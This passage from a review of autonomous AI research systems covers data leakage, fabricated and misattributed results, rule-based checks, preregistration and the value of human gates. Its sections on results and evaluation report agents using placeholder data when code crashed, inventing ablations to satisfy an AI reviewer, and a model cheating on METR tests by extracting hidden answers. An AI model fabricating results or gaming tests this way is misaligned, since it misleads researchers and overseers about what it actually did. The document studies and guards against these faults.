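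The 74% may be too high or too low. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing code and logs. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But the published prompt for detecting selection by test score ends with a question about whether the paper involves *data leakage*, which looks like a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, it may have performed worse than it could have. A stronger model might also do better.

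The study recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined the public record of 24 runnable systems, mostly in machine learning, to see how many would make this possible. Twenty (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces that a reader would need to reproduce a run. Nine (38%) report a method for checking that an idea is new, and 16 (67%) disclose how they select results.

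Some of these figures are better supported than others. A second coder reclassified ten of the systems and agreed with the first on 90% of the entries about released material, but only 60% of those about novelty checks and result selection. The second coder read only abstracts, where such details rarely appear, so the disagreement may be a poor measure of the original coding's quality. Ding and colleagues describe the rates as directional. They did not test whether the released code runs.

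Readers can be poorly informed about a system even when a survey correctly marks it "yes" on disclosure. The survey counts the AI Scientist-v2 among the systems that release traces and disclose how they select results, but a controlled experiment was needed to establish how much its judge relied on test scores. Developers' disclosures also do not oblige a system's users to attach logs to their own papers.

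### How often are the results made up?

Running an experiment on synthetic data without disclosing it is close to fabrication. Pipelines sometimes also report numbers without having run any experiment. The figure that other researchers often cite comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents research topics from machine learning workshops. The coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was assigned the experiments for ten topics. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on synthetic or placeholder data.

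The logs showed that the agent's code had crashed or lacked required software, and the agent had used simulated results instead of reporting the failure. It did this even when it had been explicitly told not to fabricate. Human reviewers, who mostly worked from the papers, caught some cases because the numbers made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5. An LLM judge with access to the code found more. Papers often quote this result as "80%", but that figure refers to eight hand-picked topics and a model from early 2025.

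Automated reviewing can make the problem worse. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a system that starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on it. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablation studies, the system's writing agent often invented some, and the review score went up. Even when told not to invent data, the agent tended to do so unless it also received enough information about the real experiments. This suggests giving the agent the full results and letting it request new experiments, so that it can respond to reviewers without inventing data.

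Evidence from 2026 shows that fabrication persists but gives no general rate. The review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which ten of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims among the accepted manuscripts. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites another study, *Into the Unknown*, that recorded 114 integrity failures. Most involved work that agents claimed but never did, or numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence.

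*Beyond fabrication* also distinguishes fabricated numbers from misattributed ones, which earlier counts blur together. A fabricated number is one that no experiment produced, while a misattributed number came from an experiment but the paper reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. A program that only searches the logs for each number in the paper would miss misattributed numbers, because they do appear in the logs.

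### Have newer systems repaired these faults?

The AI Scientist-v2 still had problems when it used a newer language model. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study at Google Cloud, tested it and four other systems on five problems in the design of computer systems, such as distributing language models across processors. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro and wrote 15 papers. The researchers then reran the submitted programs to check whether they reached the scores in the papers. They left out one problem because its scores depend on hardware speed, so the second column counts only 12 papers.

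| System | Reported score reproduced | References that do not exist | Described method matches the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Four of the AI Scientist-v2's seven failures had the same cause. Its writing model receives summaries from all four phases of the search, and in these papers it reported a score from an ablation study instead of the submitted program's score. In one paper, the submitted program scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of a variant with one component removed. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking. In one of the four papers, however, the wrong score was lower than the right one, so part of the problem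 may be that the model mixed up which score belonged to which program. Either way, the scores were misattributed because of how the pipeline passes information to the writing model. A better model may make the mistake less often, but it would still receive the same mixture of scores.

The other failures show that the second column should not be read as a fabrication rate. AutoResearchClaw's scores mostly failed to reproduce because files were missing, it had used a slightly different scoring program, or the scores varied by chance. Its description of methods is more worrying. The agent that writes the paper never sees the logic of the final program, so it made up names for algorithms and described procedures that the code did not contain. The last column is not a fair comparison for the AI Scientist-v2, because the team had to rework the system heavily for these problems and its code files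 contained leftover tuning loops.

ScientistOne, Meng and colleagues' own system, does best in every column. While drafting, it attaches a source, such as a line in a log, to each factual claim, and a separate program checks that the source exists and matches the claim. One of its papers still described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, when the code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. Meng and colleagues also designed the audit, so an independent test would be more convincing.

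More importantly, this audit does not test for the fault that the inverted scores revealed. ScientistOne chooses the program with the highest score from the same kind of evaluator that later checks it. This is reasonable for many engineering problems, where the score is the goal. But in a study that claims its method will work on new data, a score can be reproducible and still be too high because of how the pipeline chose the program. The optional second scoring program in Sakana AI's later pipeline addresses this problem more directly.

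*Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found that leakage still occurs. It started with 188 reports and code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that searches for better-performing machine learning models, and excluded 92 because something essential was missing, usually the data or the trained model. It found at least one mismatch between report and code, or a related fault, in 28 of the remaining 96. In ten, the code did something substantially different from what the report described. In seven, test data or labels had influenced training, tuning or the choice of random seed. None had a fabricated dataset.

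That zero is hard to compare with the eight out of ten in *MLR-Bench*, so it may not show progress. The two studies used different systems on different work, and an agent that invented its data might be more likely to leave a repository that nobody can check. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that excluding so many repositories may have biased their rates.

Running the code again was not enough to find the faults. In eight of the 33 repositories whose reported numbers could be reproduced, the code did not support the report's claims. Shen and colleagues also adapted an audit by Luo and colleagues that reads the code without running it, and used a newer model, GPT-5.4. This version flagged all 28 faulty repositories, but it also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones, so it was right about only 31% of the 96 and was of little help. The result is not a fair measure of the original audit, which was not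 designed for this task.

Their own tool, ReAgent, first lists the claims in a report and then looks for the code behind each one. On the same repositories, it caught 23 of the 28 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound ones. It checks only whether the report and the code agree, so a report that compares a method with a weak baseline passes if it describes that baseline accurately.

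## What can fixed rules check, and what do they miss?

ReAgent and similar tools audit a paper after a pipeline has finished it. A pipeline can also run rule checks as it works and stop when one fails. AutoResearchClaw (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), one of the five systems in the Google Cloud audit, does this at several points. Its 23 stages run from choosing a topic to verifying the citations. Language-model agents propose hypotheses, write the code, debate the results and draft the paper, and fixed code checks their output.

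### Checks on the experiment

Before an experiment starts, a program reads the experiment's code without running it. It blocks forbidden operations and looks for two faults that would make the results worthless: a score typed directly into the code, and two supposedly different conditions that share the same implementation.

The experiment then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment. The sandbox has network access while it installs software and fetches data, but firewall rules cut the connection before the experiment begins. This stops the code from downloading somebody else's results and reporting them as the experiment's output.

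The agent's code can report scores only through a scoring module that it cannot edit, so the agent cannot raise a score by rewriting the program that records it. The module does not protect against a faulty experiment. Code that tests the wrong model, or the right model on the wrong data, will still report its score through the module.

### Checks on the paper

While the experiments run, the system builds a registry of every value they produce, with the result for each seed and the mean and standard deviation for each condition. It fills in the paper's tables from this registry, which the writing agent can read but not change. Another program extracts every number from the draft and looks for it among the registry's values for the relevant condition. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces an unmatched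 number with a visible placeholder.

The registry stops fabricated numbers. Because it searches condition by condition, it should also catch many misattributed ones, such as method B's score reported as method A's. But it holds the score of every seed, so a paper that reported its best seed's score as typical would probably pass. It also checks only numbers, so it cannot catch the invented descriptions of methods that the Google Cloud audit found in this system's papers.

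The system looks up each reference in four databases by its identifier or title. This stops most references to papers that don't exist, although the Google Cloud audit still found a few. Deciding whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it takes judgement, so the system uses a language model to assess relevance. Deleting a bad reference also doesn't replace it. When Liu and colleagues inspected finished papers, they found a few gaps where citations had been, and one paper with only two citations.

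To measure what verification contributes, the team removed the registry check and ran the system without human help on ten topics. They made three attempts at each topic, kept the best, and counted a paper as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. Accepted papers rose from three to five, but the team audited the five by hand and found that three contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

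With ten topics, a rise from three to five could easily be chance, and the developers were auditing their own system. The more useful finding is that papers with unrecorded numbers still received passing scores, so a later quality review would not have made up for the missing check.

The check also treats different causes of failure alike. In a separate experiment with different amounts of human input, 13 runs failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 of them stopped at the drafting stage, where the system requires usable results before writing. The causes included missing software, a dataset that would not load, and a design too large for the time allowed. The system was right to stop, but finding the cause took further work.

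### Locked test sets and registered plans

All of these checks would still allow a pipeline to pick the most flattering of many real results. Two older safeguards address that problem.

A *locked test set* is one that the agent cannot read and whose score stays hidden until the agent has committed to a method. It prevents the fault in the AI Scientist-v2, whose judge could see test scores while choosing a winner. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) applies a strict version to simulated greenhouse experiments. An agent spends a simulated year growing crops and then recommends one set of climate controls. A private program scores the recommendation in three years of weather that the agent has never seen. The agent never learns the score, so it cannot tune its choice to the test, however many experiments it runs. Locking the test set does not ensure that weather from those years is a good test for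 a grower's actual greenhouse.

A *registered plan* is a public, dated commitment to a hypothesis, a method and an analysis, made before researchers collect data. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template for studies that use AI models as experimental subjects. Researchers fix the exact model version, the full prompts, the rules for excluding answers, the main outcome and the statistical test. They also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. A reader can then compare the paper with the plan to see whether the researchers switched to a more favourable outcome or left out an analysis.

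Such a plan can remove a lot of freedom. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, in 2,430 versions of the same experiment. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the prompt, the question and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and others showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so a researcher without such a plan could have published any of the three conclusions.

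Registration only works if the researchers don't already know the result, and anybody can run a released language model before registering a plan for it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks where any positive finding had to be false: detecting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, before such text was common, and detecting a fall in calorie intake between pairs of days when no fall had occurred on average. They looked for combinations of model and settings that produced a false finding, then tried the same settings on the next model. The false finding did not recur in 17 of 23 cases on the first task and 32 of 44 on the second. In the team's own registered run, it disappeared in six of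 seven cases.

The calorie result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold for a false finding was lenient. The team counted a finding as false if a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs, when the true rate was about 50%. A gap of three points is well within chance for 100 pairs. About a quarter of all valid combinations met the threshold, and about a quarter of the false findings carried over to the next model. Because these rates are similar, the new model worked much like an independent repeat of the experiment. A registered plan needs that independence, but with this threshold one repeat still lets many false findings through.

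A plan can also lock in a mistake. Ding and Feng registered their study and locked its code, prompts and tests using hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. Partway through, they found that some inputs to the baseline and to a prediction tool were in the wrong order. A hash check could confirm only that nobody had changed the faulty files. The researchers had to decide that the error was serious enough to depart from the plan, and work out which results it affected. They locked a corrected version, reran the affected parts, and published the original results as well.

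Registration does not make a comparison fair either. The three language models in *SlowLab* finished 4.0 to 5.6 euros per square metre behind the baseline, an optimisation algorithm. The baseline started from a standard grower's setting and used parameters fitted to earlier sites, while the models had neither advantage. Ding and Feng disclose this and describe the result as a comparison between general-purpose agents and an optimiser with knowledge of the field. A reader who wants to know whether language models are worse at planning experiments must still judge how much of the gap comes from these advantages.

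### The judgement inside a scoring rule

Even a score calculated by fixed code depends on earlier decisions about what to count. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time.

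The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. It also put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests, something it could do without editing the scoring program. The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

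| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Fixed code can apply any of these rules perfectly, but the rules suit different questions. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means, but it may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

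The choice changes both the model's score and how it compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is more than 20 times as long. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

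Passing a test can be a poor measure of success even when nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the model has not seen. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set was released in 2024. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem, and OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions.

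Some tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the problem description, so a working solution with a differently named function would fail. Other tests covered more than the task. In one case, the model had to fix one fault, but the tests checked for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked, which its model tended to fail, but that is still about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. OpenAI also found that every leading model it examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions, evidently from training data. Hiding the tests during the evaluation did not prevent this. The scoring program could run exactly as written and still fail a correct solution or pass one that the model had memorized.

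OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some of the tests also checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. This was the human reviewers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% for a review led by AI agents. The agents were still useful for finding suspicious tasks, and the reviewers' majority label was never "not broken" for a task flagged by the initial automated filter.

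### The T10 case

AutoResearchClaw produced a paper that reported accurate numbers but didn't answer its research question. The topic, labelled T10, was cross-validation, which estimates how well a model will perform on new data by repeatedly splitting the available data, training on one part and testing on the rest. The study was meant to compare ways of making these splits when choosing a model with scarce data.

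The system ran without human help and compared eight strategies, reporting an estimation bias of exactly zero with no variance for every one. Real estimates from small samples would almost never agree so perfectly, so a researcher would suspect a bug. The paper still passed the numeric check because it correctly reported the zeros in the log, and they matched the registry.

The registry check compares a number in the paper with a number in the log. It can't determine whether that number answers the research question, because the log doesn't show what the experiment was supposed to find out or what a meaningful result would look like. The zeros could accurately record the program's output and still give a reader no reason to prefer one strategy over another.

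The system's later quality review caught the failure, giving the paper 4 out of 10 when the passing score was 5, but by then the pipeline had already written up an experiment that needed repair. In a second version of the study, the system received scripted human guidance to check that the strategies gave different results and to keep its claims within the logged evidence. The resulting paper compared nine procedures, found differences between them, and scored 8.

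### Could a rule have caught it?

One reply is that T10 merely exposes a missing rule, and that researchers learn from each failure, write a new check, and gradually leave less to judgement. There is good evidence for this. The release notes in NewReleases' *github aiming-lab/AutoResearchClaw v0.3.2* list 13 categories of deficiency that the system can diagnose and try to repair. Many easy rules also remain unwritten. Fixed code could detect an abstract placed above the title, which Liu and colleagues found in all 20 papers they inspected for formatting, or a figure included twice, which they found in 16.

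In T10, however, relevant rules already existed. The instructions for writing experiment code call for a small pilot run to check that the main score varies between conditions. If the score does not vary, the program should print a warning and adjust the difficulty of the task. An automatic checker did flag the identical conditions and the zero variance during T10, and the fault was that the run continued anyway.

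Making that warning stop the run would have caught T10, and is probably worth a few false alarms in studies that compare methods. But identical results are sometimes correct. Ding and Feng replayed 12 of their simulated campaigns on another computer and wanted the outputs to match exactly, because that showed that others could reproduce their work. A rule that treated every exact match as a failure would have rejected this successful test. Researchers could exempt reproducibility checks and studies that test whether a less resource-intensive method gives the same answer, but someone would have to classify each study.

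A pipeline can also satisfy the rule without fixing the study. Meaningless numbers produced by a bug would pass a check for zero variance if they differed slightly. A pipeline that adjusts the difficulty until the methods differ has chosen a setting because a difference appeared there. That may be a sensible way to design a test, but readers need to know about it before they assume the difference would appear elsewhere.

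AutoResearchClaw does have a way to learn from past failures, but it works by giving advice to the agents. After each run, it stores lessons with a severity score s and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. A lesson's weight after t days is

w = s × 2^(−t/30)

so it halves every 30 days and falls to an eighth of its original value after 90. Liu and colleagues also tried lessons that never faded, but contradictory advice built up after about 15 runs. A fault as basic as T10's should not become less important with age. Turning it into a permanent check would avoid that, provided that someone first decides which studies the check applies to and whether a failure should stop the run.

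## At which stages does a human decision improve the result?

Human guidance rescued the T10 study, but people gave it at several stages of the pipeline, so the case can't show which stages mattered. T10 was one of ten topics on which Liu and colleagues ran AutoResearchClaw in seven modes, which differed in how much guidance the system received and at which stages.

### Seven modes on ten topics

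The system made one attempt at each topic in each mode. A run was valid if it produced a usable paper, and the passing score was again 5 out of 10.

| Mode | Where human input entered | Valid papers | Mean score of valid papers | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of all ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 |
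| Pre-Experiment | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Result analysis, paper draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 |
| CoPilot | All six stages in the two rows above | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight stages at the boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 |

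Liu and colleagues report acceptance as a share of valid papers, which leaves out the topics where a mode produced nothing usable. Failed projects also use resources, so the last column counts acceptances out of all ten topics. CoPilot, the targeted mode, still comes first with seven, but its lead over Step-by-Step shrinks from 37.5 percentage points to 20.

### What early and late guidance repaired

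Early guidance mainly made designs feasible. On topic T02, a comparison of methods that combine several models, the guidance cut the planned experiment from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But even with a workable design, the system still overstated its results, and the Pre-Experiment mode produced only three acceptable papers.

Human guidance late in the process made the claims match the measurements and kept the conclusions within the scope of the experiment. Some of the best individual papers came from the Post-Experiment mode, but only six of its ten runs were valid. A person who first sees the work at the analysis stage can't supply results the experiment didn't produce.

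Early and late guidance seem to work much better together than separately. Compared with full automation, early guidance alone raised the mean score by 0.25 points and late guidance alone by 1.05, while CoPilot, which had both, raised it by 3.24. These figures are rough because each mean covers a different set of valid papers.

A separate test on 25 topics scored the experiments without requiring a finished paper. A language-model judge used a rubric to grade the code, its execution and the analysis of the results, each from 0 to 1. CoPilot beat full automation by 0.03 on code, 0.02 on execution and 0.08 on analysis. Analysis counts for half of the overall score and accounts for nearly four fifths of CoPilot's advantage. Guidance therefore added little to the stages that the agents already handled well. The overall advantage was small, with CoPilot scoring 0.648 and full automation 0.596,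 and Liu and colleagues attribute most of their system's lead over its rivals to its design rather than to human input.

### How far to trust the seven-mode comparison

A difference of two valid papers in the table is probably noise. Full-Auto produced eight and Post-Experiment six, although the two work identically until the analysis stage because neither receives guidance before then. Most invalid runs in this study failed for lack of usable results, which guidance that late could hardly have caused.

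Larger differences are uncertain too. If the modes were independent samples, Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small groups, would give p = 0.07 for seven acceptances against two, and p = 0.65 for seven against five. The modes were tested on the same topics, so a topic-by-topic comparison of scores could be more sensitive. On topics where both modes being compared produced a valid paper, CoPilot scored 3.21 points higher than Full-Auto and 2.16 higher than Step-by-Step. The evidence that some guidance helps is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence that guidance at six stages is better than guidance at 23.

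The reason Step-by-Step did worse is also unclear. According to Liu and colleagues, each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had all of CoPilot's guidance, plus approvals at other stages. They think these extra approvals "add noise without information". But approving a stage without changing anything should do little harm, and the experiment can't show whether the approvals or chance caused the worse result.

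The claim that fewer interventions can be better depends on how many there were in each mode, and Liu and colleagues give inconsistent counts. Their table lists 6 interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while their text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot can also pause when the system is uncertain, which might explain its 13 extra interventions. That would not explain the 6 extra in Step-by-Step, which already stops at every stage. Liu and colleagues also write that Gate-Only is the only mode with ten valid papers, although their table shows ten for Step-by-Step as well.

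The "human" input came from scripted expert interventions, not a live researcher, so the comparison does not show whether a busy person would have noticed the same problems. The T10 script targeted the fault that had spoiled the unguided run. If the people who wrote it already knew about that fault, they had an advantage that a supervisor of a new study would lack.

The T10 scores have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues label them as coming from stage 20, the pipeline's own quality review, where CoPilot also receives human input. Scores from independent readers who did not know which mode had produced each paper would have been more convincing.

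More computing might provide some of the benefit of human guidance. In the ablation study described earlier, the full system made three unguided attempts at each topic, and the best attempts averaged 5.62, higher than any guided mode except CoPilot. Choosing the best attempt inflates that average, and only three of the ten papers passed. Still, a fair test of human input would give the unguided system the same extra time and money.

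### Human gates in social science

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger experiment in empirical social science, comparing two versions of a pipeline that chooses a question about a dataset, estimates an effect and writes a paper. Both versions used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, with identical prompts for the reasoning tasks they shared.

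In the constrained version, called HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), fixed code prepares the data and calculates the estimates. A person decides at three gates: which question to study, whether the identification strategy is sound, and whether to publish. An *identification strategy* is the argument for treating a statistical association as cause and effect. In the unconstrained version, the language model writes the code that prepares the data and calculates the estimates, and the pipeline moves from stage to stage without human approval.

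The full experiment had 280 runs. The main part used 200 of them, with 25 runs of each version on each of four datasets. Three experts graded every run without being told its version, and the majority decided the grade.

| Outcome | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| The data can answer the question | 83% | 37% |
| The causal identification is credible | 65% | 31% |
| The text is consistent with the results | 78% | 29% |
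| The run has a critical failure | 16% | 72% |

In the last row, only 16% of the constrained runs had a critical failure, even though 35% lacked credible identification. The scoring rule probably explains the difference. When a person withheld a paper because of a flaw, Zhu and colleagues counted the run as successful containment instead of a failure. If every run that missed a criterion had a critical flaw, people must have withheld at least 19 of the 100 constrained papers.

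Both ways of counting are useful. A journal editor wants to know how many bad papers arrive, so the fall from 72% to 16% is the right comparison. Someone paying for the research wants to know how many sound papers come out, and on the same assumption that number rose from 28 in 100 to at most 65. People approved at most 81 papers, and 16 of those, or about one in five, still had a critical failure.

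The unconstrained version could not withhold a paper, so every flaw counted against it. A fairer test of the first two gates would also have let a person reject the unconstrained version's finished papers, so that the publication gate could not explain any remaining difference. The withheld papers may also have weakened the blinding, because a person could refuse to publish only in a constrained run.

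### Separating the gates from the fixed code

The remaining 80 runs formed an ablation study on two of the datasets. Zhu and colleagues switched the fixed code and the human gates on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination. These are the runs that failed:

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and estimates | 4 of 20 (20%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Code written by the language model | 9 of 20 (45%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

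Fixed code reduced failures from 23 in 40 runs to 11 in 40, a larger drop than human gates produced (from 21 to 13). Among the runs with fixed code, the 20 with gates had three fewer failures than the 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.48 on Fisher's exact test). Part of the gates' apparent benefit must also come from the scoring rule, since a flawed paper could be withheld only in runs with a gate.

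Zhu and colleagues report that removing both safeguards raised the failure rate by 50 percentage points, while removing only one raised it by 15 or 25, depending on the safeguard. They suggest that the safeguards strengthen each other, but call this finding exploratory. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by ten points, or two runs out of 20.

It is not obvious how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, errors in data processing or execution were the primary cause of only one failure in each version, so the language model's code was rarely the main problem. The biggest reductions were in invented references and other fabrications, from 21 to 3, and in text that contradicted the results, from 18 to 3. Fixed code could reduce contradictions by giving the writing agent reliable estimates, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce invented references.

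The ablation also switched all three gates together, so it can't show which human decision mattered most, but one case gives a hint. The proposed study would measure how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation by comparing rural and urban residents before and after the scheme began. This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. The question was reasonable and passed the first gate. Fixed code then found that the trends had diverged before the scheme started. Early drafts played this down and restricted the sample to try to repair the design. Later rounds of automated review took the problem more seriously, and at the last gate the human researcher judged it fatal and refused to publish.

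A pipeline may not need a person to ensure that its research questions are feasible. In an earlier study of 14 runs, *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gave the agent proposing questions a list of the dataset's variables and a statistical summary. The data could answer 69 of the agent's 79 questions (87%), compared with 34 of 82 (41%) when it knew only the dataset's name and a broad topic. This improvement came before anyone had chosen among the questions. Without the list, the most common fault was using a variable that the dataset did not contain, which a rule check can detect. In the T02 study, a program could have compared the expected running time with the time limit, but choosing which 60 combinations to keep would still take judgement.

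In the same 14 runs, automated revision seemed to improve the presentation of a study more than its idea. Between the first and final drafts, the mean clarity score rose from 4.3 to 6.4 out of 10, while the mean novelty score rose from 5.2 to 5.5. Zhu and Wang note that the scoring may be circular, because the language model that wrote the papers also scored them.

### How much carries over to machine learning?

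HLER's use of fixed code carries over only partly to machine learning. HLER can prepare code for its estimates in advance because many social scientists use the same few statistical methods. Machine learning research often studies a new training procedure, which needs new code. A team can still use fixed code to split the data, calculate the metric and record the score.

The high rate of identification failures may carry over less well to machine learning, because researchers there can usually assign the conditions themselves. Social scientists often work with data on choices that people made for their own reasons. In another HLER run, for example, people tended to change their health insurance when they retired, and poor health had influenced when they retired. Modelling could not separate the effect of the insurance from the reasons for having it. Machine learning researchers face a related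 problem when the methods they compare also differ in tuning or training data, but they can run another experiment to separate the causes.

The constraints may help more on unfamiliar data. The constrained version failed in 12% to 20% of runs on all four datasets. The unconstrained version failed in 64% to 72% of runs on three of them and in 88% on the fourth, a population register from China under the Qing dynasty. A search of PubMed, a database of medical literature, returned two results for that dataset and more than 5,000 for each of the others. A mathematical model of how to divide a researcher's attention had led Zhu and colleagues to predict larger gains on unfamiliar material. The pattern is only suggestive, because each group had 25 runs and the smallest gain was not on the best-known dataset. But research at the edge of a field is also unfamiliar, so a pipeline that does well on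 standard problems may need more supervision on new ones.

Zhu and colleagues did not record how long people spent at the gates or whether different people would have decided differently. They used only one language model, and expect other models to fail in different ways and at different rates.

### Other tests of human involvement

Agent Laboratory, one of the two systems that Luo and colleagues tested for hidden faults, provided early evidence in 2025. Its users could set how often they gave feedback, and according to Liu and colleagues, its developers reported that human participation at each stage improved quality. In the seven-mode comparison, Step-by-Step also did better than full automation, but the results suggest that the same guidance may work better at a few well-chosen stages.

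*PaperClaw* (2026) reports a less favourable result for human input. A person can accept or change the system's proposed answer at every gate, and the system then reruns only the affected stages. A guided run and an autonomous run both scored 7.0. Another autonomous run stalled before producing any measured results, and its draft scored 3.0. The developers concluded that guidance mainly helps runs that would otherwise fail. This is plausible, but the guided and autonomous runs covered different topics, so differences in topic difficulty could hide a real benefit or create an apparent one.

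*Dr. Claw* (2026) divides research into ideas, experiments and publication, and recruited seven doctoral researchers in AI. Live logs recorded their work with the Dr. Claw system, but they reported their times for work without AI or with ordinary chat tools from memory, which is a weakness in the comparison. Raters scored the output of each stage without knowing which of the three ways of working had produced it, but the participants had not done the same tasks under the same circumstances.

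A cleaner way to measure the value of a human decision is to change one stage and keep the others the same. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) does this with short stories. Each story goes through six stages, including planning, writing and reviewing, and a person does one of them while AI agents do the rest.

The closest equivalent in AI research comes from Meta, where Li, Jin and colleagues (2026, *Aligning Autoresearch*) asked an agent to build benchmarks that test the research skills of other agents. A benchmark that every model already passes is of little use, so lower scores from the tested models are better, provided the tasks are sound. To prevent the agent from writing impossible tasks, the system required a working reference solution and had a language model judge each benchmark on five criteria, including correctness and feasibility.

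Before the work began, the agent received no human direction, one sentence stating the goal, or a detailed specification with a selected list of sources. On one benchmark, models had to decide whether the authors' reply to a peer review resolved the reviewer's objection. The scores out of 100 were:

| Model attempting the benchmark | No direction | One sentence | Detailed specification |
|---|---|---|---|
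| Muse Spark 1.1, which also built the benchmark | 90 | 84.4 | 43.5 |
| Muse Glimmer | 84 | 83.7 | 51.2 |
| Nemotron, not used to guide the revisions | 80 | 81 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, not used to guide the revisions | 98.0 | 83.1 | 65.9 |

One sentence about what to measure made little difference to the scores of three of the four models, but detailed instructions on how to measure it lowered every score substantially. This suggests that human decisions helped more in designing the benchmark than in choosing its topic. However, the detailed instructions also gave the agent better sources, so the benefit did not come from human decisions alone. The results also depended on the topic. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the detailed instructions reduced Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

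The column without direction is a weak control. It comes from a single run in which the agent chose its own subject, so the subject changed along with the amount of guidance. Muse Spark also judged quality, and it might have missed faults in benchmarks it had built itself.

Li and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of human guidance during the work. The agent started from a detailed specification and completed five rounds of revision on a third benchmark, about bugs that worsen a model's training without crashing the program. The researchers then split the run into two branches. In one, a person looked at the results and told the agent what to do next, while in the other the agent continued alone. The guided branch produced the harder benchmark. The branches shared everything up to the split, so differences in topic or starting design can't explain the result, but luck could, because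 only one run was split.

The benefit of detailed early direction fits with how agents plan studies themselves. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents matched the choices in human papers poorly when they generated ideas, chose baselines or planned evaluations. They came closer when they wrote up findings that the researchers had given them. But a choice that differs from the human one may be as good or better. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

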